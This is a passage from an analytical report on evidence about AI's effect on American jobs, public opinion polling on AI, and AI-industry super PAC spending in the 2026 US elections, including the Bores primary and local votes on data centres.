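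The effect may also come later. When the Yale data ended in March 2026, the best AI agent could complete about 4% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. By November, the best agent could complete 41.3%. Employers also need time to reorganise their work, and may put off unpopular cuts until they have a better excuse. Goldman's economist Joseph Briggs found that companies had historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The bank expected hiring and firing to stay low for another year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

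The prediction that AI will reduce employment later is weak if nobody says when. Goldman's version can be tested in a recession, which would show whether companies cut deeper in occupations exposed to AI and left those jobs empty during the recovery. Optimists rely on a null result from chatbots that needed constant supervision, which gives little reason for confidence about agents that can finish a project alone.

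### The missing white-collar jobs

The most striking evidence of a change is a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, which promotes retraining. The United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if pre-pandemic growth in those jobs had continued, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026).

The researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in white-collar jobs to the present. On that trend, the country would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million more than the 31.9 million it has. White-collar employment fell by about 700,000 after April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The remainder of the gap is jobs that would have been added if the trend had continued. The researchers say that most of the missing workers were never hired, rather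 than laid off.

This kind of estimate is sensitive to the trend line. If the underlying growth rate since 2019 had been a quarter of a percentage point lower each year, for example because the population was ageing, the expected number of jobs would be more than half a million lower and the gap would be over a third smaller.

AI's share of the gap is even harder to estimate. The fall began five months after ChatGPT's release, when few businesses had reorganised around it. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. Their evidence from job advertisements is more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertisements was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. The difference is modest, and interest rates also affect those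 industries differently from others.

The report's subtitle sounds more confident than its caveats. The Burning Glass Institute's website gives it as "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", followed by a phrase about new routes between jobs. RAISE US, which tests retraining schemes, also has a stake in the subject. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) lists AI and technology companies among its backers, along with other large employers and philanthropies. RAISE US has more to do if the disruption is large, while its backers in the AI industry might prefer a lower estimate. Neither interest changes the employment figures, which anyone can compare with a different trend.

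RBC, a Canadian bank, also finds the largest shortfalls in finance, insurance and information services, but says it is too early to blame AI. It argues that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the remaining workers' output per hour should be rising quickly. The spread of computers and the internet brought productivity growth above 3% a year, whereas the latest quarterly figure RBC cites was equivalent to 0.8% a year. One quarter's figure is unreliable, but productivity growth is a sensible test of whether AI is replacing workers on a large scale.

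Another way to estimate missing jobs is to compare a company's staff with its sales. Poleg (2026), in *Are You Unhired or Unfired?*, calculates that nine large software companies had about 185,000 fewer employees at the end of 2025 than their earlier pattern would predict, a shortfall of 16%. This method accounts for slow sales, but sales per employee can also rise because a company raises its prices or rents out more computing power. Software companies are also not typical employers.

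The *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) from Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, shows that demand for the roles most exposed to AI has fallen relative to the least exposed since October 2022. However, total staff numbers grew faster at companies that adopted AI than at those that did not. This comparison alone does not show whether AI helped those companies grow, because successful companies may have had more money to spend on AI.

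### Call centres

Call centres should show an early effect, since answering routine questions is one of the things chatbots do best. Major American companies have cut thousands of customer support jobs at home, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*.

But in the Philippines, one of the industry's largest centres, the number of call centre workers nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator. Some economists explain the growth by suggesting that companies may offer more service when it becomes cheaper, an effect like the one Jevons noticed with coal.

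The American cuts and the Philippine growth may also be connected. Companies in rich countries may be closing their own call centres, giving the simple calls to chatbots and sending the difficult ones to cheaper workers abroad. AI can make that move easier. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. Fortune also cites research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. Others quoted in the article think the industry survives because AI still can't do the work well enough.

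The Philippine total nearly doubled in nine years, but most of that period came before ChatGPT, so the total does not show whether growth has slowed since chatbots arrived. Growth averaged almost 8% a year over the period, and a rate well below that after 2022 would suggest a slowdown. AI could be the cause, but so could weak demand from American clients or the difficulty of growing quickly from a larger base. An advocate who cites only the American cuts or only the new jobs abroad leaves out part of the change in employment.

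### Goldman Sachs's estimates

Goldman published its latest figures on 1 December 2026. According to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Goldman economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. They also estimated that construction jobs linked to data centres had grown by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the overall construction trend.

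The layoff and construction figures are not comparable, so subtracting one from the other does not show that AI created 111,000 jobs. The layoff figure has the same weaknesses as Challenger's count of announced cuts, and the construction figure is an estimate of unusual growth, not a count of people.

Goldman's industry comparison is more informative than either total. Goldman found weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Outside manufacturing, employment also grew more slowly in industries that had adopted more AI, and the relationship was statistically significant. Something other than AI could still explain this, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

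News outlets drew quite different headlines from the same note. Fortune compared the layoffs with the larger number of construction jobs. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reported for Futurism that a few industries were taking "a real hit", but warned against blaming AI alone. He quotes Dong saying that AI's impact had become "increasingly visible in recent months", and says that in October Goldman saw it spreading from technology to finance, telecommunications and administrative services. In August the bank had said the effects were limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. Both descriptions fit an effect that is small nationally but growing in some parts of the economy.

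Older workers who lose a job may do worse than the national figures suggest. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that Goldman found workers aged 35 and over were hit hardest and that finding a job took about five weeks longer. This does not contradict the payroll studies in which experienced workers kept their jobs, because those who lose work to AI can lose a lot even if there are few of them.

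Other estimates of gains and losses are no easier to compare. SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026) reports that in September 2026 The Economist estimated that AI had created about a million American jobs since mid-2023, against 200,000 layoffs. This comparison favours AI because it sets a broad estimate of new jobs against a narrow count of lost ones.

A survey of workers produced estimates many times higher than the others. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6% said they had found one that did not exist before AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Applied to roughly 160 million American workers, those shares would mean almost 5 million jobs lost and nearly 10 million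 gained. People may have misjudged why they lost a job or been generous about what counts as a new one, and a few careless answers can inflate estimates of rare events. The survey does suggest that losing a job to AI is still uncommon.

Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* explains that standard labour data struggle to capture work created by new technologies. Statisticians have to classify someone who checks a chatbot's answers under an existing occupation, so new kinds of work can take years to appear in the data. This makes it easier for optimists to exaggerate the number of new jobs and for pessimists to overlook them.

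### How many businesses and workers use AI

Slow adoption is the simplest explanation for the small effects so far. In late 2026, 25% of American workplaces used AI, according to Census Bureau figures cited by Lichtenberg. The share was above 60% among computing and publishing firms, but growth had slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees. The survey has asked a broader question since November 2025, so comparing figures from before and after the change would exaggerate the increase.

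The share of workers who use AI is higher than the share of businesses that do. In a survey by Hartley and colleagues, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, 46% of American adults were using AI language models at work by the summer of 2025. The figures for workplaces and workers are compatible, partly because large employers are more likely to use AI. If a company with 505 employees uses AI and 99 shops with five employees each do not, then 1% of the businesses use AI, but they employ just over half of the workers. Some employees also use AI without their employer's involvement. In Denmark, about 40% had used chatbots at workplaces that neither encouraged nor supplied them.

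How much people use AI roughly limits its effect as an assistant. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 28% of workers used chatbots daily at the Danish workplaces that did most to promote them. If those workers each got 10% more done and nobody else gained anything, average output per worker would rise by about 2.8%. The employers could then produce the same amount with almost 3% fewer people, but many would use the extra capacity to do more work, as most of the Danish users did.

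The limit does not apply to AI that works without a human partner. A company that replaces its telephone staff with a voice bot has no employees left in that department to report using AI in a survey. Surveys of workers therefore measure augmentation better than automation.

Yotzov and colleagues (2026), cited by Humlum and Vestergaard, found that many firms had adopted generative AI but saw only limited effects on employment or productivity. Companies that have gained little from AI have little financial evidence to justify replacing staff with it, though some may cut jobs in order to produce a gain.

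AI adoption could speed up. Another 28.2% of workplaces told the Census Bureau that they expected to use AI within six months, and businesses have lately underestimated how much they would use it. Actual use in late 2026 was 2.3 percentage points higher than they had predicted six months earlier.

Forecasts suggest that wider adoption of AI could displace many more workers than have lost jobs so far. Goldman forecasts that AI could displace one in 11 workers. *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consulting firm McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), forecasts that the United States will create more jobs than automation replaces over the next decade. But it estimates that about 11 million workers in shrinking occupations may have to find different work, with a range of 6 million to 16 million. Only about one in seven of them could move into a growing occupation with little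 or no retraining.

### Jobs from building data centres

David George's reply to forecasts of job loss relied partly on data-centre construction, which has created jobs. Goldman's estimate of how far construction employment exceeded its trend rose from 212,000 jobs in June 2026 to 319,000 in December. In November, American employers cut 6,000 jobs overall, but specialist contractors working on non-residential buildings added 8,800, and manufacturers of metal parts, computers and electronics added 6,500. Lichtenberg quotes an economist who called data-centre work the "one area" that was still a bright spot.

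The figure of 319,000 may overstate how many extra people are working, because Goldman measured it against construction in general. If 100 electricians leave housebuilding for data centres, the employment gap between the two widens although nobody has gained a job. Even if it is accurate, the estimate is about 0.2% of American employment.

Most of this work is also temporary. Suppose a data centre takes 1,500 people two years to build and then needs 100 people to run it. Construction provides 3,000 years of work, which the permanent staff would take 30 years to match. Builders stay employed only if new projects start as fast as old ones finish, so a fall in AI investment would end many of these jobs even if people kept using AI. Factory jobs making the equipment depend on the same investment.

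In early October 2026, builders were working on a data-centre campus in St. Francisville, Louisiana. Such work helps electricians only if they live nearby or are willing to travel. A local politician deciding on such a project should ask how many jobs will remain once the building is finished.

Build American AI, the issue group in the Leading the Future network, warned in a sample script for influencers that China might take American jobs. None of the employment research shows that this has happened. The studies measure exposure to AI in general or the use of particular products, mainly ChatGPT and Claude. Both are American, so if Americans have lost jobs to AI so far, American AI is the more likely cause.

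### The main claims about jobs

The verdicts below are based on the evidence available in early December 2026. "Undecided" means the evidence is compatible with both the claim and its opposite.

| Claim | Who makes it | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has not destroyed jobs on a large scale so far | Ben Horowitz | Stable occupational mix in the Yale data to March 2026; unemployment of 4.1% in October | Supported |
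| Technology never reduces the total number of jobs and never will | Marc Andreessen | Past recoveries support the first half, but Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the creation of new tasks had weakened | Unsupported as a law |
| Permanent mass unemployment is a fantasy | David George | History favours him, but earlier machines could not follow people into new jobs | Undecided |
| Building data centres creates many jobs | David George | 319,000 construction jobs above trend, by Goldman's estimate (Lichtenberg) | Supported, though most are temporary |
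| China will take American jobs | Build American AI's sample script | No employment study attributes losses to Chinese AI | Unsupported |
| AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs by 2030 | Dario Amodei | Young workers' employment in exposed jobs has fallen relative to other jobs, but far too slowly so far | Undecided |
| AI has made it harder for young people to start office careers | People who warn of job losses | Several studies find a relative decline; they disagree about its size and cause | Undecided |
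| AI is to blame for 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs | Some readings of the Burning Glass report | The gap depends on the trend line, and its authors name other causes (Irwin and Brown) | Undecided |
| Layoffs credited to AI show how many workers it has replaced | Some employers and headlines | The counts record employers' explanations and omit unfilled vacancies | Unsupported |

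## What the public thinks, and whether the campaigns changed minds or votes

Americans were already wary of AI when Leading the Future launched in August 2025. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked them since 2021 whether the "increased use" of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Year of poll | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
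|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |

Nearly all of the change came between December 2022 and August 2023. ChatGPT had just become available, and in May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Pew's figures do not separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of the warnings. The AI super PACs did not exist yet, so they could not have caused the change.

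In Gallup's polls for Bentley University, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years stayed at about three quarters from 2023 to 2025. But in Quinnipiac University's polls, the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Dario Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs came between those two polls, but so did many layoff announcements.

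Fear of extinction from AI is common but does not seem to have grown. In April 2023, YouGov found that about 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. In mid-2025, it found about 43%. This is some evidence against the theory that wealthy donors have been teaching the public to fear extinction, because they spent a great deal between those dates.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI president defends Trump donations, refuses to comment on ICE* cites Pew's 2025 finding that 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high. An NBC News poll in March 2026 found that 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The matching numbers do not show that opinion stood still, because the polls asked different questions, and someone can rate the risks as high but think the benefits are greater.

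Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries surveyed by Pew. In its 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI. The share was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. Neither American super PAC network campaigns in Italy, so people can evidently become this concerned without those campaigns.

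### How the question changes the answer

Polls about the same Californian bill show how much a sponsor can influence the result. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers of the largest AI models test them for catastrophic risks. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, polled Californians about it three times that summer and found 59% to 70% in favour. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against.

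The institute's question described safety tests and liability for companies that failed to take precautions and whose models then caused catastrophic harm, but it did not mention any costs. The Chamber's question described a new state agency, fines of tens of millions of dollars for small start-ups that disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and companies leaving California. Both questions were one-sided, but the Chamber's was also misleading, because the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train and so would have affected few small start-ups.

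Few respondents can have known much about SB 1047 beforehand, so most were reacting to the description they had just read. The gap of at least 31 points shows how much that description affected their answers. Neither result shows what voters would think after hearing both sides.

In 2025, Gallup asked Americans a fairer question, which stated the drawback of each option. It asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Respondents chose rules over speed by 80% to 9%. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which former Google chief Eric Schmidt founded to help America compete with China, sponsored the poll. The group had no obvious reason to want that answer, which makes the result more credible. The question still didn't specify how much slower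 development would be, or whether China would slow down too.

### Experiments with messages

Researchers test which messages change people's opinions by randomly assigning people to read different messages and then comparing their answers. A poll can record a change of opinion but cannot show which message caused it.

In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about harms it already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. Every group was more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

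This is the best available test of the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public, and its results contradict the complaint. But Hoes and Gilardi measured what individuals worried about shortly after reading a few headlines. They did not measure how newspapers divide their space or how senators divide their time, both of which are more limited than a person's capacity to worry. Critics such as Sarah Shoker, who said that extinction had crowded out discussion of military AI, may still be right about newspapers and senators.

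Warnings about jobs also change what people believe, but have had little effect on the policies they want. In *No Rage Against the Machines*, the political scientist Baobao Zhang (2022) describes three experiments in which American workers read about the effects of automation on employment. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

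In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Zhang and Anil Menon later tested whether urgency would increase support for measures such as retraining or a basic income. In a survey of about 2,400 American adults, they told some that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 and others that it would arrive in 2030 or 2060. Reading these forecasts made people somewhat more worried about jobs, but even the 2026 date did little to increase support for the measures. If that pattern holds outside surveys, a forecast like Amodei's can worry people without building much support for his remedies.

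There is less evidence on messages about China. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, Zhang and Allan Dafoe had some participants read about the dangers of an AI arms race. Those participants favoured cooperation with China over greater spending on military AI. The survey predates ChatGPT and the present rivalry, and its participants saw nothing like the videos that Build American AI paid influencers to make.

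Research on political advertising suggests how much the super PACs could expect to influence votes. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) combined 59 experiments, with about 34,000 participants in total, that tested 49 advertisements. Seeing an advertisement changed vote choice by an average of 0.7 percentage points. Most of the advertisements came from a presidential race, where voters already knew the candidates. An advertisement could have more effect in a primary, where many voters know nothing about any of the candidates and cannot rely on party labels.

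The effects of advertising also fade. During the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues randomly assigned about $2 million of broadcast advertising across the state, with the agreement of the incumbent's team. Daily polls showed that the ads strongly affected voting preferences, but the effect soon disappeared. A group that wants a lasting change in opinion about AI therefore has to keep paying for ads or find a message that events keep confirming.

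### Whose voices the news carries

Most people hear about AI from the news, which super PACs don't directly fund. *An Industry-Led Debate?* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about a company's products, announcements or initiatives. People from industry made up a third of the sources, almost twice the share from academia.

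The study is old, and it is hard to know how well its figures describe American news in 2026. Even if companies still dominate the coverage, they no longer all have the same message. A count of sources by employer would classify both Amodei's comments on extinction and Jensen Huang's reply as industry views, so a useful new study would also record what each person said.

### The New York 12th District

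The two networks came closest to a direct contest over Alex Bores, a 35-year-old state assemblyman who had once worked for Palantir and had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In October 2025 he entered the race to replace Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman whose district covers the middle of Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the winner of the June 2026 primary was likely to take the seat.

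Leading the Future set out to stop Bores. In this race, unlike most others, voters heard the industry's own argument. An early advertisement warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to Michigan Public. *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the industry had spent more than $2.4 million against Bores by early April. By primary day, the total had passed $8 million.

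The safety side spent more than twice as much to defend him, $19 million according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Most of that money came from Public First's super PACs, and nearly $2 million came from You Can Push Back, a committee that the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen set up.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly, who won with 39% of the vote. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came a distant third. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and on the night he won he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them on protecting children, jobs and the environment. In the autumn he endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

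Lasher's phrase was politically useful but not quite accurate. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* says the company has not donated to any super PAC, candidate or campaign. Anthropic barred the use of its gifts in elections. The money came from people connected with the companies and from other donors.

Although Leading the Future defeated the candidate, it did not defeat his policy. That may matter little to the group if it mainly wanted to influence other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the safety side had wanted to say it had "elected a vocal AI regulation champion". The safety side spent $19 million but cannot make that claim.

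Neither result shows what effect the advertisements had. Lasher was the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Measuring the effect of the AI money would require knowing how Bores would have done without it. He might have lost by more without the $19 million. Or he might have remained an obscure assemblyman if Leading the Future had ignored him, since the attacks raised his profile and brought his defenders' money into the race. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of ...", according to Bot Mutiny. As the losing candidate, he had reason to look for a consolation, but the winner's later statements suggest he was right.

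### The November results

In April, Shaw reported that the industry's groups had won nearly every race they had spent money on. They did much worse in the general election on 3 November. The Democrats won control of Congress, and the committees that favour rapid AI development struggled to win races with their money, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026).

Among competitive races, Leading the Future spent the most on the Senate race in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it supported the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" during the campaign. Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reports nearly $4.1 million, including spending on Graham's primary runoff. Late filings or a committee that only one of them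 counted could explain the difference.

South Carolina had not elected a Democratic senator since 1998, so something much bigger than AI advertising was influencing the race there. The other competitive races that White lists support the same conclusion.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1m for the Republican, from groups linked to Leading the Future | Republican lost |
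| Michigan Senate | Just over $1m for the Republican, from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | Republican lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for the Republican, from the same group | Republican lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for the Republican in his primary, from Public First's network | Republican lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for the Republican in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her later, from the Guardrails Alliance | Republican lost |
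| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against the Republican, from Public First's network; $977,000 for the Democrat in his primary, from You Can Push Back | Republican lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for the Republican in his primary, from Public First's network | Republican won |

The candidate's party predicts the result in six of the seven races. The source of the AI money predicts very little, since Public First's network supported one Republican who lost and one who won, and opposed a third who lost. Public First's own defeat in Alabama suggests that the results reflect a bad year for Republicans, which is a simpler explanation than the one the group offered. Stan quotes Public First calling the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

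### The votes on data centres

Direct votes on AI infrastructure gave a much clearer result. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Ballotpedia's figures and CNBC's results. Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where residents rejected an extra review for industrial projects, including data centres. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts thirteen states, presumably because her tally includes other kinds of vote or other dates.

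Many of the margins were very large. Ruddock lists five Ohio communities where restrictions passed with more than 70% of the vote, and Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, won all ten charter amendments it supported. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter.

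The industry did campaign on this subject. Ruddock reports that Build American AI spent heavily in Ohio, citing an analysis by DeSmog, a site that investigates the energy industry and its lobbying. The advertisements may have had some effect, since support for restrictions might have been higher without them. But if they only reduced that support from 75% to 70%, for example, they achieved little for their donors, because the industry still lost.

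Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, attributes these votes to concern about electricity bills, local control and the speed of construction. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, stresses utility costs and pollution, and traces the opposition to years of work by Black environmental organisers. The votes were not on whether AI is dangerous, and a person who uses ChatGPT every day and never thinks about extinction could still vote against a noisy data centre that uses a lot of electricity. The towns were also not typical, since a measure usually reaches the ballot only where people are already angry.

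An NBC News exit poll suggests that the feeling extends beyond those towns. Stanciuc reports that 76% of voters would oppose a new data centre in their community, and that 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But in a June comparison of 39 issues by the research firm Blue Rose, AI ranked 29th in importance, though it had risen faster than any other issue.

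Part of the difference is probably real, because the rogue AI incidents and the calls for a slowdown came after June. But the method also matters, because people asked about one issue can call it a major factor without placing it above others, as a ranking requires. The NBC question also combined AI with data centres, so a voter worried only about electricity prices would have answered yes. The 56% figure is therefore weak evidence that most Americans voted on AI policy.

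Candidates who opposed the building boom did well, but Ruddock points out that statewide victories rarely depend on a single issue, and voters were also angry about prices, corruption and immigration raids. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after promising a moratorium on data centres. Abbott had told the state's regulator in September to stop issuing permits, so by election day the two candidates differed less on data centres than their campaigns implied. Industry money did not stop politicians in Texas from moving towards the voters' position.

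### Why the spending totals differ

Journalists have published several totals for the Bores race and for the whole election. Most are compatible once it is clear what each includes.

| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than $15m | Spending for and against Bores, shortly before the primary | Michigan Public |
| $21.3m | Spending on Bores by the Leading the Future and Public First networks only | Sledge |
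| About $23m | More than $8.1m against Bores and about $15m for him | Stan |
| $27m | $8m against Bores and $19m for him from all safety-side super PACs | Rogelberg |
| More than $50m | AI-related super PACs in all races, up to late June | Rogelberg |
| $50.7m | The two main networks, primaries only | Sledge |
| $79m | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races, whole election | Stan |
| $250m | Crypto and AI super PACs together | White |

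Subtracting Leading the Future's $8.2 million from Sledge's total for the Bores race leaves about $13 million for Public First. Adding the money from Larsen's committee brings that to about $15 million, the figure Stan gives for Bores's supporters, although Stan attributes all of it to Public First. The rest of Rogelberg's $19 million must have come from other committees or later filings. By Sledge's figures, the two networks spent about two fifths of their money for all primaries on this one in Manhattan.

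The $250 million total is the easiest figure to misuse. White reports that crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. More than $64 million of that was crypto money spent trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. The $74.7 million is therefore a good measure of how badly the crypto industry's method did in 2026, but it provides little evidence about AI.

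### What wins and losses cannot show

A super PAC can build an impressive record by backing candidates who would win anyway. Fairshake, the crypto committee that Leading the Future copied, claimed success in 86 of 93 races (about 92%). White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half its money went to candidates who lost.

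The pattern is the same when AI money is included. A snapshot from White's tracker (*Election results*) shows that crypto and AI super PACs had achieved their aim in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91%. But only 72% of the money had been spent on the winning side, because they spent much more where the result was in doubt. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Wins in those seats would show only that the group chose candidates who were already likely to win.

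Coppock and colleagues' estimate helps show where money could matter. If an advertisement moves 0.7% of voters from one candidate to the other, the gap between them changes by 1.4 percentage points. That can decide a very close race. It doesn't change the result in a seat that one party wins by 30 points, though the winner may be grateful for the support.

Losses are also hard to interpret, because committees often spend most on candidates who are in trouble. Heavy spending can therefore accompany defeat even if the advertisements help. Polls on AI are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Gizmodo reports that Greg Brockman told WIRED he was spending more on politics because the public was turning against AI. If bad polls cause the spending, more spending will coincide with worse polls whether the advertisements work, fail or backfire.

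A reliable estimate would need an experiment like the one in Texas, with a committee randomly choosing where its advertisements ran. Comparing neighbouring areas that received different amounts of the same campaign would be less reliable. Even if either method found an effect on votes, that would not show that opinions about AI had changed, since most of the candidate advertisements never mentioned AI. According to White, Alliance for a Better Future did run one in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit". The Republican lost, but the group had spent only $81,000 in the race, too little to conclude anything from the result.

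### Altman's verdict

In early October, before the midterm results were in, Sam Altman told Politico that the industry's spending on the campaigns was clearly not working. He did not expect political spending to improve people's view of AI, and thought the industry should deal with the problems that worried them. He also doubted that President Trump's new name for the technology would help.

Altman's emphasis had changed since August, when he said that the industry's leaders had done a poor job of explaining AI's benefits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026). That diagnosis implies that the industry needs to communicate better, while his later one implies that it needs to make safer products. The two are compatible, but the evidence favours the later one, since TechNet had been advertising AI's benefits since 2023 and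 the public remained about as worried as before.

Altman had his own reasons for saying so. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped pay for the campaign, OpenAI's staff were angry about it, and the company had recently begun to support stricter rules. His remark is still informative because others with a stake in the campaign behaved as if they agreed. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million and that the matter had become "so much of a distraction". Hashim and Irwin report that the investor Ron Conway regretted his gift and that Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026.

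Dayen (2026) suggests in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* that even the industry's richest donors held back because their help might hurt a candidate. Sledge quotes observers who explain Leading the Future's retreat to safe seats the same way. The group may also have retreated because it wanted allies in the next Congress and saw no reason to spend money on candidates who might lose. Andrews's nickname for Graham shows how an opponent could exploit a connection with AI, although nobody has measured how many votes the nickname won.

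### The fear of being next

Much of a super PAC's influence may never show up in votes. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that these committees partly aim at "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future signaled that it would target anyone who pushed for regulation without consulting the industry, while Public First signaled that such people would have wealthy backers. If a legislator quietly drops a bill after watching the Bores race, the election results won't show it. The Campaign Legal Center argues that the spending can determine whether a newly elected official supports a particular proposal, though the threat can work without many such cases.

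Critics point to crypto as a worrying precedent. Fairshake helped to defeat Sherrod Brown in 2024, and in June 2025, 18 Senate Democrats voted for a law on stablecoins (digital currencies tied to the dollar) that the industry wanted. The vote alone doesn't show why they supported it. Some may have feared losing their seats as Brown did, while others may have thought it was a good law or had voters who owned crypto.

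So far there is little sign that politicians have kept quiet about AI out of fear. Lasher became more outspoken about regulation after he won. Candidates for governor in several states promised to halt data centre construction while Leading the Future still had tens of millions of dollars to spend. The group even gave $200,000 worth of support to Nathaniel Moran, a Texas congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Hashim and Irwin. That support would have made any warning to other politicians less clear.

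All of these people spoke up, but the theory is about people who did not. A better test would compare members of Congress before and after August 2025, when Leading the Future announced its plans. If fear matters, members facing a difficult primary should have become less willing to sponsor AI safety bills than retiring members, who had no election to lose. Interviews with former staff could also reveal bills that never reached the public record.

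White thinks the losses in November weakened the threat, because much of these committees' power over Congress came from their reputation for winning. Brown's return to the Senate is a particularly visible counterexample to that reputation. But most members of Congress have more to fear from a primary than from a general election, and in a primary, a few million dollars can introduce voters to an unknown challenger. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores.
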